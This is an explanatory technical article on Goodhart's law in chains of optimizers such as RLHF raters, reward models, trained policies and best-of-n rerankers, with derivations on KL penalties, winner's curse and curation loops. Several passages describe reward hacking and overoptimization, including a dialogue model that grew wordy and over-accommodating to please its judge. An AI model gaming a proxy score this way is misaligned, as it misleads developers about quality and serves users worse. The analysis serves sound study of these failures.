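# How proxy error adds up, multiplies or cancels along a chain of optimizers

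## Chains of optimizers and how error enters them

An optimizer is any procedure that searches among options for ones that score high on some measure. The measure is rarely exactly what the people running the procedure want. A school system wants educated pupils but measures exam results, and a company training a chat assistant wants helpful answers but measures how highly a scoring model rates them. A measure that stands in for the real goal is called a proxy. Proxies tend to become less useful once someone optimizes them, which is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

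Many AI systems run several optimizers in sequence, each with its own proxy, and errors in an early proxy carry over to later stages. Whether these errors add up, multiply or cancel depends on how the stages connect and on how one defines error.

### Goal, proxy and error

Let V stand for the goal, the quantity that people really want, and U for the proxy, the score that the optimizer pursues. The proxy error X is the difference between them, so that

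U = V + X.

The notation follows Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Each letter stands for a number for a single output. For example, an answer worth 3 points that scores 5 has an error of 2. Some authors use the opposite sign. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines the "proxy gap" as goal minus proxy.

The subtraction makes sense only when U and V share a scale. Even then, a large error can be harmless, because only error that varies between outputs can make selection go wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If a scoring model gives every answer ten points too many, it still ranks the answers perfectly.

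### A chat assistant as a chain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. An assistant built this way, with a reranker added at the end, is a chain of four links. Human raters compare pairs of answers. The reward model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and gives any answer a score. The policy, which is the language model under training, shifts towards answers with high scores. For each user request, the reranker draws several answers from the finished policy and returns the one that scores best.

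Raters are already a noisy proxy for what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and favoured the same option in 68% of 75 cases, and in 17 of the 29 cases where their original preference had been slight. Raters can also be consistent but wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe labellers who choose options that only appear to match their intent. The reward model then adds its own errors, because it may lack the capacity to fit the preferences or may overfit the comparisons it has.

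Unlike the earlier links, the policy and the reranker can do damage without misjudging anything, because they apply selection pressure that favours whatever the earlier links overrated. Measuring the damage requires knowing V, which is usually impossible, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of the goal and trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold model.

Rerankers of this kind exist outside toy examples. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports a score of 84.8% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and the compute of 256 independent samples. The model Anthropic deployed at the time did not include this method. Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

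### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

The reranker's procedure is best-of-n: draw n answers independently, score each, keep the highest. Raising n raises the selection pressure.

Policy training usually applies pressure through a different objective, which rewards high scores and charges for drifting away from the starting model:

maximize (average U) − β × KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under π than under π₀. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an answer that has become ten times likelier contributes about 2.3 nats to the average. The penalty is meant to keep the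 policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate.

The objective has an exact solution, exponential tilting, which reweights each answer y by its score:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(U(y)/β).

With β = 1, scoring two points above another answer multiplies an answer's relative odds by e², or about 7.4. Substituting U = V + X splits the weight into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so an error that adds to the score multiplies the probability. Nobody computes this solution directly for a language model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the normalizing constant would require a sum over every possible continuation, and that training only approximates the result.

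Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but its divergence has a simple formula. Rank all the policy's possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given answer. For a random answer u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection has raised that answer's probability. The divergence is therefore the winners' average of log n + (n−1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n among winners,

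KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 100 this comes to 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. It grows slowly with n. A thousand draws give 5.9 nats, and Gao and colleagues used 60,000 draws to reach roughly ten. Earlier work had treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. For example, a model with only two equally likely answers can move at most log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is. The formula is a close approximation when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the draws.

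KL divergence is a reasonable measure of how strongly a single method has optimized, but a poor way to compare different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimization, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to the score.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and sorts these effects by mechanism.

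*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Selecting for a high score U selects for both a high true value V and a high error X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores four points above average is then worth, on average, only two points above average, and the other two points come from error. If the variances differ, the real share of the excess is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), a rule that Gao and colleagues derive. This share is positive, so the true value still improves as the score rises, but by less than the score suggests. Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, can break the rule. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional failure as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

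*Extremal* failure happens when optimization moves outside the range of the training data. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better. The model extrapolates this pattern, and the policy produces answers longer than any in the training data. At some point the extra words stop helping, but the score keeps rising. The goal can then decline as the proxy rises, which researchers call overoptimization.

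*Causal* failure occurs when an intervention raises the proxy without changing what made it informative, as when a teacher raises the recorded grades but the pupils know no more. *Adversarial* failure requires a second agent with its own goals, such as the people in colonial India who, according to a doubtful story, bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

### Three ways to connect stages

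The raters and the reward model are **nested proxies**. Each proxy imitates the one before it, and only the last is used as an optimizer's target. If the raters' judgment is V + X₁ and the reward model reproduces it with an error X₂, the final score is V + X₁ + X₂. Many developers now replace some of the raters with an AI judge, which can add another proxy. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting target as a compression of another model's approximation of human values.

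The policy and the reranker are an example of **repeated selection**, in which each stage selects among what the previous stage produced or let through. Training has already tilted the policy towards high scores before the reranker picks the highest-scoring of its outputs. Whether the reranker uses the same reward model or a separate one matters a good deal, because reusing the model favours the same mistakes a second time. The chain changes from nesting to selection at the point where the reward model is used to train the policy.

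**Feedback** means that the outputs of one optimized stage become training data for the next. The assistant described so far has no feedback. The developer would add it by fine-tuning the policy on the reranker's winners (rejection sampling), or by asking raters to judge the new policy's answers and training a new reward model on their verdicts. The original chain also trains its reward model on raters' labels, but this isn't feedback because no optimizer has yet used that reward model to select the answers. Wahi distinguishes a policy that keeps adapting to a fixed evaluator from a loop in which people also revise the evaluator. Revising the evaluator can add new information about the goal, but it may not. Wang and colleagues argue that the evaluator and policy often settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

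### What adds, what multiplies

Error adds up when each stage contributes an amount to the total. It multiplies when each stage scales what it receives by a factor. It cancels when errors from different stages or judges offset one another, making the total smaller than the sum of their individual sizes.

On any single answer the errors of nested proxies simply add, signs included. Over many answers the picture depends on the unit. Give the goal a variance of 9 across the assistant's answers, the raters' error a variance of 7, and the reward model's own error a variance of 9, all of them independent and normally distributed. The standard deviations of goal, raters' judgment and reward-model score are then 3, 4 and 5. Now let a reranker choose the best of 100 answers from a policy that has had no reward training, first by the raters' judgment and then by the reward model. The best of 100 draws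 from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives:

| What one counts | Choosing by raters | Choosing by reward model | Effect of the extra proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 7 | 16 | adds 9 |
| Correlation with the goal | 0.75 | 0.60 | multiplies by 0.8 |
| Winner's score minus its worth | 4.4 | 8.0 | adds 3.6 |
| Winner's worth, above average | 5.6 | 4.5 | multiplies by 0.8 |
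| Loss against choosing by the goal itself | 1.9 | 3.0 | adds 1.1 |

So one chain is additive in error variance and multiplicative in correlation, with nothing changed but the unit.

Correlation matters because it determines how much mild optimization of a proxy improves the goal. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that under exponential tilting the initial gain in the goal equals √2 × correlation × the goal's standard deviation × √KL. For the reward model above, optimizing to a KL of 0.1 nats raises the goal by about 0.8 points, while optimizing the goal directly would raise it by 1.3. They also warn against relying on correlation alone. It averages over all outputs, but optimization concentrates on the high-scoring ones, where two proxies with equal correlations can differ.

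The gap between the winner's score and its worth is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bid tends to exceed the item's worth. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives it as (1 − h²) × σ × κ, plus a term for error common to all candidates. Here h² is the share of score variance that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of the draws, in standard deviations. For the reward model, these values are 0.36, 5 and 2.5, which gives the 8.0 in the table. This unit follows neither rule exactly. The reward model's error alone would produce a gap of 5.3, but it adds only 3.6 to the gap from the raters' error.

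A choice can be good even when the gap is wide. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on picking treatments from randomized experiments, distinguishes the gap (the overestimate of the chosen option) from regret (the true value forgone by choosing it). *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges. An offset that applies to every answer to a given prompt adds its full amount to the gap but causes no regret. The gap matters to someone who wants to forecast the assistant's quality, while someone who only wants good answers should look at regret.

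Whether errors cancel depends on how they are correlated. The variance of X₁ + X₂ is the sum of the two variances plus twice their covariance. If raters overrate long answers and the developer subtracts a length penalty from the reward, the two errors tend to offset each other. In the example, a correlation of −0.5 lowers the total variance from 16 to about 8, while a correlation of +0.5 raises it to about 24. Averaging several judges is another common way to reduce error. For J judges whose errors have equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the averaged error as σ² × (1/J + ρ(J−1)/J). Four judges with uncorrelated errors cut the variance to a quarter of a single judge's. At a correlation of 0.5, four judges leave 62.5% of it, and adding more judges at that correlation cannot bring it below half.

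## Independent noise in a proxy of a proxy

In the example above, the reward model added 9 to the error variance and multiplied the correlation with the goal by 0.8. Both results follow from the assumption that each proxy copies the previous one with a new error, unrelated to the goal and to every earlier error. Real chains often violate this assumption, but it is the natural place to start because it lets us calculate almost everything exactly and rules out some kinds of damage.

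An AI judge placed between the raters and the reward model adds a third error to the final score. For k layers,

U_k = V + X₁ + X₂ + … + X_k.

Constant offsets are harmless, so each error averages zero here.

### Variances add

As with two errors, the total variance is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Independent errors have no covariance, which leaves

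Var(X₁ + … + X_k) = σ₁² + … + σ_k²,

where σᵢ² is the error variance of layer i. If every layer has the same standard deviation σ, the typical error of the whole chain is σ√k. Four layers produce twice the error of one layer, and a hundred layers produce ten times as much. The growth is this slow because independent errors partly offset one another by chance. If all layers overrated the same answers by the same amount, the total would grow in proportion to k.

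### What a high score is worth

For a single layer and a proxy score of u, the rule that Gao and colleagues derive reads in full:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The last factor is the goal's share of the variance. High scores need correcting downwards because excellent answers are rarer than good ones. A score of 3 may come from an answer worth 3 with no error or from an answer worth 2 with an error of +1, and there are more answers worth 2.

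The formula requires V and X to be independent and V to be normally distributed. If X is also normal, the formula is exact. To prove this, we measure each variable from its mean and write V as bU plus a remainder, where b = Cov(V, U)/Var(U) makes the remainder uncorrelated with U. Because V and X are independent, Cov(V, U) equals Var(V), so b is the goal's share of the score's variance. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score u, and the average of V at that score is bu. Gao and colleagues also cover an error that is not normal but always stays within a narrow band around its mean. The formula is then approximate, and its inaccuracy becomes negligible compared with Var(X) as the band narrows.

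The extension to k layers needs no new idea, since a sum of independent normal errors is itself normal. With all quantities measured from their averages,

E[V | U_k = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + σ₁² + … + σ_k²).

If the goal has variance 1 and each of three layers adds error with variance 0.25, the factor is 1/1.75, or about 0.57. An answer that scores 3.5 then has a true value of 2 on average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested this kind of shrinkage on Qwen language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites, and the loop scores them on a small set of test questions. The score is a noisy proxy for accuracy on questions in general, and the noise shrinks as the set grows. The researchers picked each round's best rewrite using 8 to 256 questions, then measured its advantage again on held-back questions. The share of the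 advantage that survived was close to what the variances implied, with an average discrepancy of 0.064 across nine settings. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage was real. The formula, which assumes normally distributed true effects, overestimated the surviving share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. Using the observed distribution of true effects instead cut the discrepancy to 0.034.

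### Correlations multiply

The correlation between the goal and the last proxy is Cov(V, U_k) divided by the two standard deviations. The covariance is again just Var(V), so the correlation simplifies to sd(V)/sd(U_k). By the same reasoning, the correlation between one proxy and the next is sd(Uᵢ₋₁)/sd(Uᵢ). Multiplying these link by link gives

sd(V)/sd(U₁) × sd(U₁)/sd(U₂) × … × sd(U_k₋₁)/sd(U_k).

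Every intermediate term appears once above the line and once below, so the product telescopes to sd(V)/sd(U_k). For a goal of variance 1,

correlation = 1/√(1 + σ₁² + … + σ_k²).

The formula for the product of the correlations contains the sum of the variances, so adding variances and multiplying correlations are two ways to describe the same accumulation of error. In the three-layer example, the links have correlations of 0.894, 0.913 and 0.926. Their product is 0.756, or 1/√1.75.

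The product rule requires each layer to depend on the goal only through the layer before it. Without that condition, two links with correlations of 0.9 can give an end-to-end correlation anywhere from 0.62 to 1, depending on whether the errors reinforce or offset each other.

### Three layers and a hundred draws

If a reranker keeps the best of 100 answers, the expected maximum κ is 2.51 standard deviations. People often approximate κ by √(2 log n), which would give 3.03. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against this approximation unless n is enormous. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a much better formula, (0.2069 × ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which equals 2.50 for n = 100.

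The winner's score is on average κ × sd(U_k), and its worth is κ × sd(V) × correlation. For a goal of variance 1 and layers of error variance 0.25:

| Noisy layers | Variance of the score | Correlation with the goal | Winner's score | Winner's worth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
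| 3 | 1.75 | 0.76 | 3.32 | 1.90 | 1.42 |

Each layer raises the winner's score and lowers its worth, but the drop in worth shrinks with each layer. The first layer lowers worth by 0.26 points and the third by 0.15, because the third adds its noise to a score that is already noisy.

A developer who knows the variances can remove the gap by multiplying every score by 0.57. The winner's score then falls from 3.32 to 1.90, which is an unbiased forecast. But the same answer wins, so the rescaling doesn't recover the 0.61 points lost relative to a perfect score.

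Some learned models apply this shrinkage themselves. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of its target given the features it can use, so it underrates the best answers and overrates the worst. Its error then correlates negatively with its target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case with such a dependence. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among answers that score above a high threshold m, the average goal value approaches

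m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, the fraction is the share in Gao and colleagues' formula. When c = −b, the fraction equals 1 and the gap disappears, but this is possible only if the goal varies more than the error. So a chain of well-calibrated imitators may show no inflation and still choose poorly.

### Constant noise and constant correlation

Over a long chain, correlation with the goal falls much faster if each layer has a fixed correlation with the previous one than if each layer adds a fixed amount of independent noise. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive layers, the correlation with the goal is 0.73 after three layers, 0.35 after ten and less than 0.0001 after a hundred. If each layer instead adds error with variance 0.25, the correlation with the goal is 0.53 after ten layers and 0.20 after a hundred.

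The two chains diverge because keeping the correlation between adjacent layers constant requires noise that grows. To keep that correlation at 0.9, the variance of the score must rise by a factor of 1/0.81 at every layer. The first layer needs an error variance of 0.23, the third 0.36 and the tenth 1.56. A chain behaves this way if each imitator misses a fixed fraction of its target's variation, including the variation added by earlier errors. If each imitator instead misses by a fixed amount, the noise stays constant and the correlation between the last score and the original target falls only as one over the square root of the number of layers.

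Rescaling can hide the growth in noise. If the developer standardizes every score to a variance of 1, each layer of the 0.9 chain appears to add the same noise, while the part of the score that comes from the goal shrinks.

Constant noise can mislead in the opposite direction. Each layer's correlation with its immediate target rises along the chain, from 0.89 at the first layer to 0.96 at the tenth, because each target varies more than the last and is therefore easier to track. Much of that extra variation is earlier error. A developer who checks each model only against its immediate predecessor would see steady improvement while the correlation with the goal dropped to 0.53.

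### Which errors reach the next layer

Some rater mistakes don't end up in X₁. If a tired rater picks at random, the mistake affects one comparison, and a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons mostly averages it out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measured this by replacing some of a reward model's training labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of whether reward models recognize the better answer, was 0.80 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.76 with half and 0.72 with three quarters. It fell to about chance (0.53) only when all the labels were random.

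More data does not remove errors that raters repeat. If raters consistently prefer long answers, the reward model just learns that preference more accurately. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies vision-language models that train on their own outputs, draws a similar distinction. Label noise unrelated to the input leaves the learned optimum unchanged up to substantial noise rates, while noise concentrated on the model's own mistakes reinforces them. In the formulas, σ₁² should therefore consist of the raters' repeated errors and any random noise left after averaging over the data. Estimating it from how much raters disagree with themselves on a single comparison would overstate it.

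Gao and colleagues' main experiment has no rater layer in this sense. Their synthetic labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so all the proxy error came from the reward model's imperfect imitation of the gold model.

Published correlations for a single link vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which the correlation between an AI judge and human experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 AI judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human annotators. If a reward model had a correlation of 0.9 with a judge at that 0.69 median, the product rule would put its correlation with the experts at 0.62.

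That product predicts the gain from reranking only if the correlations are computed among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that agreement was about which prompts had good answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing among the answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. Under the normal model, the correlation equals the fraction of the best possible gain that selection captures, so one would expect the judge to capture 27%, but it captured 21%.

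Ties, which the normal model does not allow for, probably explain part of the shortfall. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two candidates per choice, asking the judge to compare the answers directly raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%, so much of the "noise" in this link came from the format of the question.

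### Why more optimization still helps

If goal and error are both normal, the goal keeps rising however hard one optimizes the proxy, because its share of the variance is positive. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that independent normal error cannot cause a decline for any bounded goal either, including one that takes only the values right and wrong. At a score u, the slope of the expected goal is

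Var(V | U = u) / Var(X).

A variance cannot be negative, so a higher score never implies a lower expected goal value. Raising n in best-of-n only makes higher scores more likely, so it cannot lower the winner's average goal value. The same result holds for any number of layers because independent normal errors sum to a normal error. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, normal error produced no decline at any of six correlation levels, with up to 512 draws.

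Policy training behaves the same way. If goal and error are normal, the earlier formula for the initial gain under exponential tilting holds at every KL divergence. Optimizing a policy against the three-layer reward model to 3.6 nats, the same KL divergence as best-of-100, raises the goal by about 2.0 points and the score by about 3.6.

The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* quotes John Maxwell's view that with unrelated noise of roughly constant size, one is still best off "maximizing the heck out of that proxy". But the noise means more draws are needed. The three-layer reranker needs about 1,300 to match the worth of the best of 100 answers under a perfect score.

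A developer who inspects only the highest-scoring answers may get a worse impression of the proxy. In the three-layer example, the correlation between score and goal is 0.76 over all answers but 0.34 among the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for normal variables this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, even though the average goal value keeps growing, which they call "benign" Goodhart. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional error may not deserve the name Goodhart, because the relationship between proxy and goal persists under selection and the correlation drops only because the range of scores is narrower. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. The choice of how hard to optimize depends on the average goal value, which does not fall as the threshold rises.

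Extra noise can appear to improve quality if the developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. If a perfect score rejected the worst 5% of answers, the accepted answers would be worth 0.11 on average. With the three noisy layers and the same cutoff, only 89% pass, and their average worth is 0.16. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) shows that independent normal noise can have this effect when the noise-free filter would accept more than about 80% of candidates. The filter still makes worse decisions, because it also discards more answers that deserved to pass. Lu and Smits also prove that scaling up the noise never raises the average worth of accepted answers when the fraction accepted is fixed.

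All of this depends on independence, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. A reviewer of the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called independence implausible, since people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains. Gui and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail even with normal error if the error has a larger spread on bad answers. The most extreme scores then come mainly from bad answers, and best-of-n can do worse than random choice. One proxy that failed this way in their simulations had a rank accuracy of 0.83. The guarantee can also fail when errors are independent but have heavy tails.

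Evidence from human ratings suggests that independence is a poor default assumption. Choi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how much mild optimization of a proxy would improve human-rated quality. The first used only the variances, which are enough if the error is uncorrelated with the goal. The second measured how the proxy and goal vary together and added a correction for curvature. The second predicted held-out gains better on summaries, translations and other rated text, though the curvature correction may account for part of its advantage.

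Outright declines are stronger evidence, because independent normal noise cannot produce them at any number of layers. Gao and colleagues drew this inference from their own curves, in which the gold score eventually fell. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) reports a severe case. The goal was a model that replies as a person would. The proxy was similarity to the real reply and completeness of information, and a small language model's ratings stood in for both. Training steadily raised those ratings, but the share of comparisons in which human annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one fell from 36.5% to zero. The trained model had become wordy and over-accommodating, a style that the small model rated highly but people disliked.

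## Selecting repeatedly with the same score or with fresh scores

When a chain selects more than once, as when a reranker follows reward training, the outcome depends on whether later stages repeat the errors of earlier ones. Suppose every stage measures the same goal V. The developer can use one reward model throughout, which gives every stage the same error X, or a new model at each stage, with independent errors X₁, X₂ and so on. In most real chains, the errors partly overlap.

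### Exponents add

KL-penalized training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), up to a constant. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that this is the only optimum. For any policy π, the training objective equals

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*),

where π\* is the tilted policy and Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the starting policy. The first term is the same for every π, and the second is zero only when π = π\*.

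Now let a second stage start from π\* and pay a penalty for drifting away from π\*. It multiplies the probabilities again. After k stages with the same β,

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp((U₁(y) + … + U_k(y))/β).

The weights multiply, so their exponents add. The chain therefore gives the same result as a single optimizer of the summed score, regardless of the order of the stages. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) suggests reading the formula with the starting policy as a prior and the reward as evidence. A fresh score then adds new evidence, but reusing the old one counts the same evidence twice.

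All this depends on which policy the penalty uses as its reference. If the second stage is still penalized for its distance from π₀, its optimum is π₀ × exp(U₂/β), and the first stage has no effect on it. Pressure accumulates only when the developer resets the reference to the current policy. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, recommend such resets when the original policy rarely produces correct answers. However, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that repeated resets can accumulate tilt.

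### One score, used k times

If all k scores are the same, their sum is kU = kV + kX. The goal V and the error X both grow k-fold, so their ratio stays the same. The final policy is the one a single stage would reach with a penalty of β/k, so four stages at β = 2 produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.5.

Reusing a proxy therefore moves the policy further along the curve that one stage with that proxy would follow, without adding a new kind of failure. With independent normal noise, the goal rises along the whole curve, so reuse helps. If the curve has a peak, reuse can move the policy past it, where the goal starts to fall.

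A chain can move far from its starting policy even when each stage moves only a little. Suppose the goal and the error are independent normals, each with variance 1. At β = 2, each of four stages moves 0.25 nats from the one before, but the last policy is 4 nats from the first. When every stage tilts in the same direction, the square roots of the divergences add, so k equal steps produce k² times the divergence of one step.

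Wahi gives a reason to track the total KL divergence from the starting policy. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, optimization can raise the average overestimate by at most M × √(KL/2), regardless of the number of stages. The bound doesn't apply to normal errors, which have no such range, and it can be loose where it does apply.

*BOND* (2024) observes that best-of-n on samples from a best-of-n distribution is equivalent to best-of-n² on samples from the original distribution, because the best of the group winners is also the best answer overall. The values of n multiply across rounds, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

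*BOND* builds a training method on this. The policy learns to imitate the best of two answers from a reference copy of itself, then the new policy becomes the reference copy and the process repeats. On a summarization task, training towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 raised the reward until it levelled off, which happened soonest for best-of-4. The repeated version kept raising the reward with only two or four answers at a time, and had the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

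Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can start to degrade once n passes a threshold. In a chain that keeps using the same reward model, the safety margin is the gap between that threshold and the product of n over all the stages.

### Rounds of curation

The same mathematics applies when people choose among a model's outputs and a developer trains the next model on their choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, begin with the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images per request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged images end up in public datasets. In the paper's mathematical model, a user picks one of K candidate images, each with probability proportional to exp(r),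 where r is the reward the user attaches to that image. The developer then trains the next generator only on the picked images.

As K grows without limit, each round multiplies an image's probability by exp(r), divided by the average of exp(r) over the current generator's images. After t rounds, the total factor is proportional to exp(t × r), so the generator matches the optimum of KL-penalized training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking favourites have the same effect as reward training with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, even though no one computes a reward or sets a penalty. If users share a bias, the rounds amplify it along with their other preferences.

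The equivalence assumes the limit of many candidates. With K candidates, one round raises an image's probability by less than a factor of K, because an image can't be picked more often than it appears. An image whose exp(r) is 100 times the average would become 100 times as likely in the limit, but only about 3.9 times as likely with four candidates. When rewards differ only slightly, expanding the choice formula shows that each round applies (K−1)/K of the full exponent, or three quarters for K = 4. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that for bounded rewards the discrepancy in the high-reward regions shrinks at least as fast as √(log K / K). The equivalence also assumes that each generator reproduces the distribution of picks exactly and sees no other data, which is rarely true of models that train on their own output.

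Repeated selection by one reward also stops having any effect once all the images have the same reward, even if some are much better than others by the true goal. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for a bounded reward, the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r), and that this variance eventually vanishes, leaving all the images with the same reward.

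### Fresh scores

If each stage has a new, independent error, the scores sum to kV + X₁ + … + X_k. The goal term grows in proportion to k, while the standard deviation of the summed errors grows only as √k, as in a nested chain, so the error shrinks relative to the goal by a factor of √k.

Suppose the goal and the errors are independent normal variables, the goal with variance 1 and each error with variance σ². Tilting a normal variable by exp(t × variable) shifts its mean by t times its variance and leaves its variance unchanged. After k stages, the goal's mean has risen by k/β in either chain. The mean of the single error in a reused score has risen by kσ²/β, while the mean of each of the k errors in fresh scores has risen by only σ²/β.

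Shifting a normal variable costs a KL divergence of (shift)² / (2 × variance), and the costs of independent variables add:

reused score: 2KL = (k/β)² × (1 + σ²)

fresh scores: 2KL = (k/β)² × (1 + σ²/k)

The goal gained per unit of √(2KL) is therefore 1/√(1 + σ²) with a reused score and 1/√(1 + σ²/k) with fresh ones. For σ² = 1 and four stages, that is 0.71 against 0.89. With β = 2 the two chains develop as follows:

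| Stages | Goal gained, either chain | Overestimate by the reused score | Overestimate by each fresh score | KL, reused | KL, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.50 |

At a given penalty, fresh scores don't improve the goal any faster than a reused score, but they cause less drift. Raising the score's own error accounts for 2 of the 4 nats of drift with a reused score, and 0.5 of the 2.5 nats with fresh scores. If both chains may drift 4 nats, the fresh one raises the goal by 2.5 points instead of 2.0.

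A sequence of soft stages with fresh scores ends at the same policy as one stage that averages the k scores and uses a penalty of β/k. It has the same statistical benefit as a panel of k judges with uncorrelated errors. Best-of-n breaks this equivalence, because a stage that passes on only its winners discards what it knew about their scores. Take 100 answers, with goal and error variance both 1, and split them into ten groups of ten. One score picks each group's winner, and a second score picks among the ten winners:

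- If the second score is the same as the first, the result is ordinary best-of-100, with an average worth of 1.77.
- If the second score is fresh, the average worth is about 1.9.
- Averaging both scores over all 100 answers gives 2.05, but takes 200 evaluations instead of 110.

Fresh scores have this effect only if all of them are applied to every answer. Falahati and colleagues study a loop in which each pick uses one of two rewards at random and the next model trains on the pooled picks. Pooling averages the two weights instead of multiplying them. If one answer scores 2 on both rewards and another scores 4 on one and 0 on the other, two successive stages at β = 2 multiply the weight of each answer by e², or 7.4. Pooling at β = 1, with equal normalizing constants, multiplies the first answer's weight by 7.4 and the second's by 27.8. Pooling therefore strongly favors an answer that a single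 reward badly overrates. Falahati and colleagues want this, because their rewards represent groups with different tastes and pooling preserves some of what each group likes. When all the rewards measure the same goal, pooling loses most of the benefit of fresh errors.

### Training on a reward model, then reranking with it

Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on F, the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher. If the reranker uses the reward model from training, F and the training weight both depend on the answer only through its score U. Two answers with the same score then keep their relative odds from the starting policy through both training and reranking, even if one is much better than the other. Reranking with the same model therefore can't undo an error that training has made more likely.

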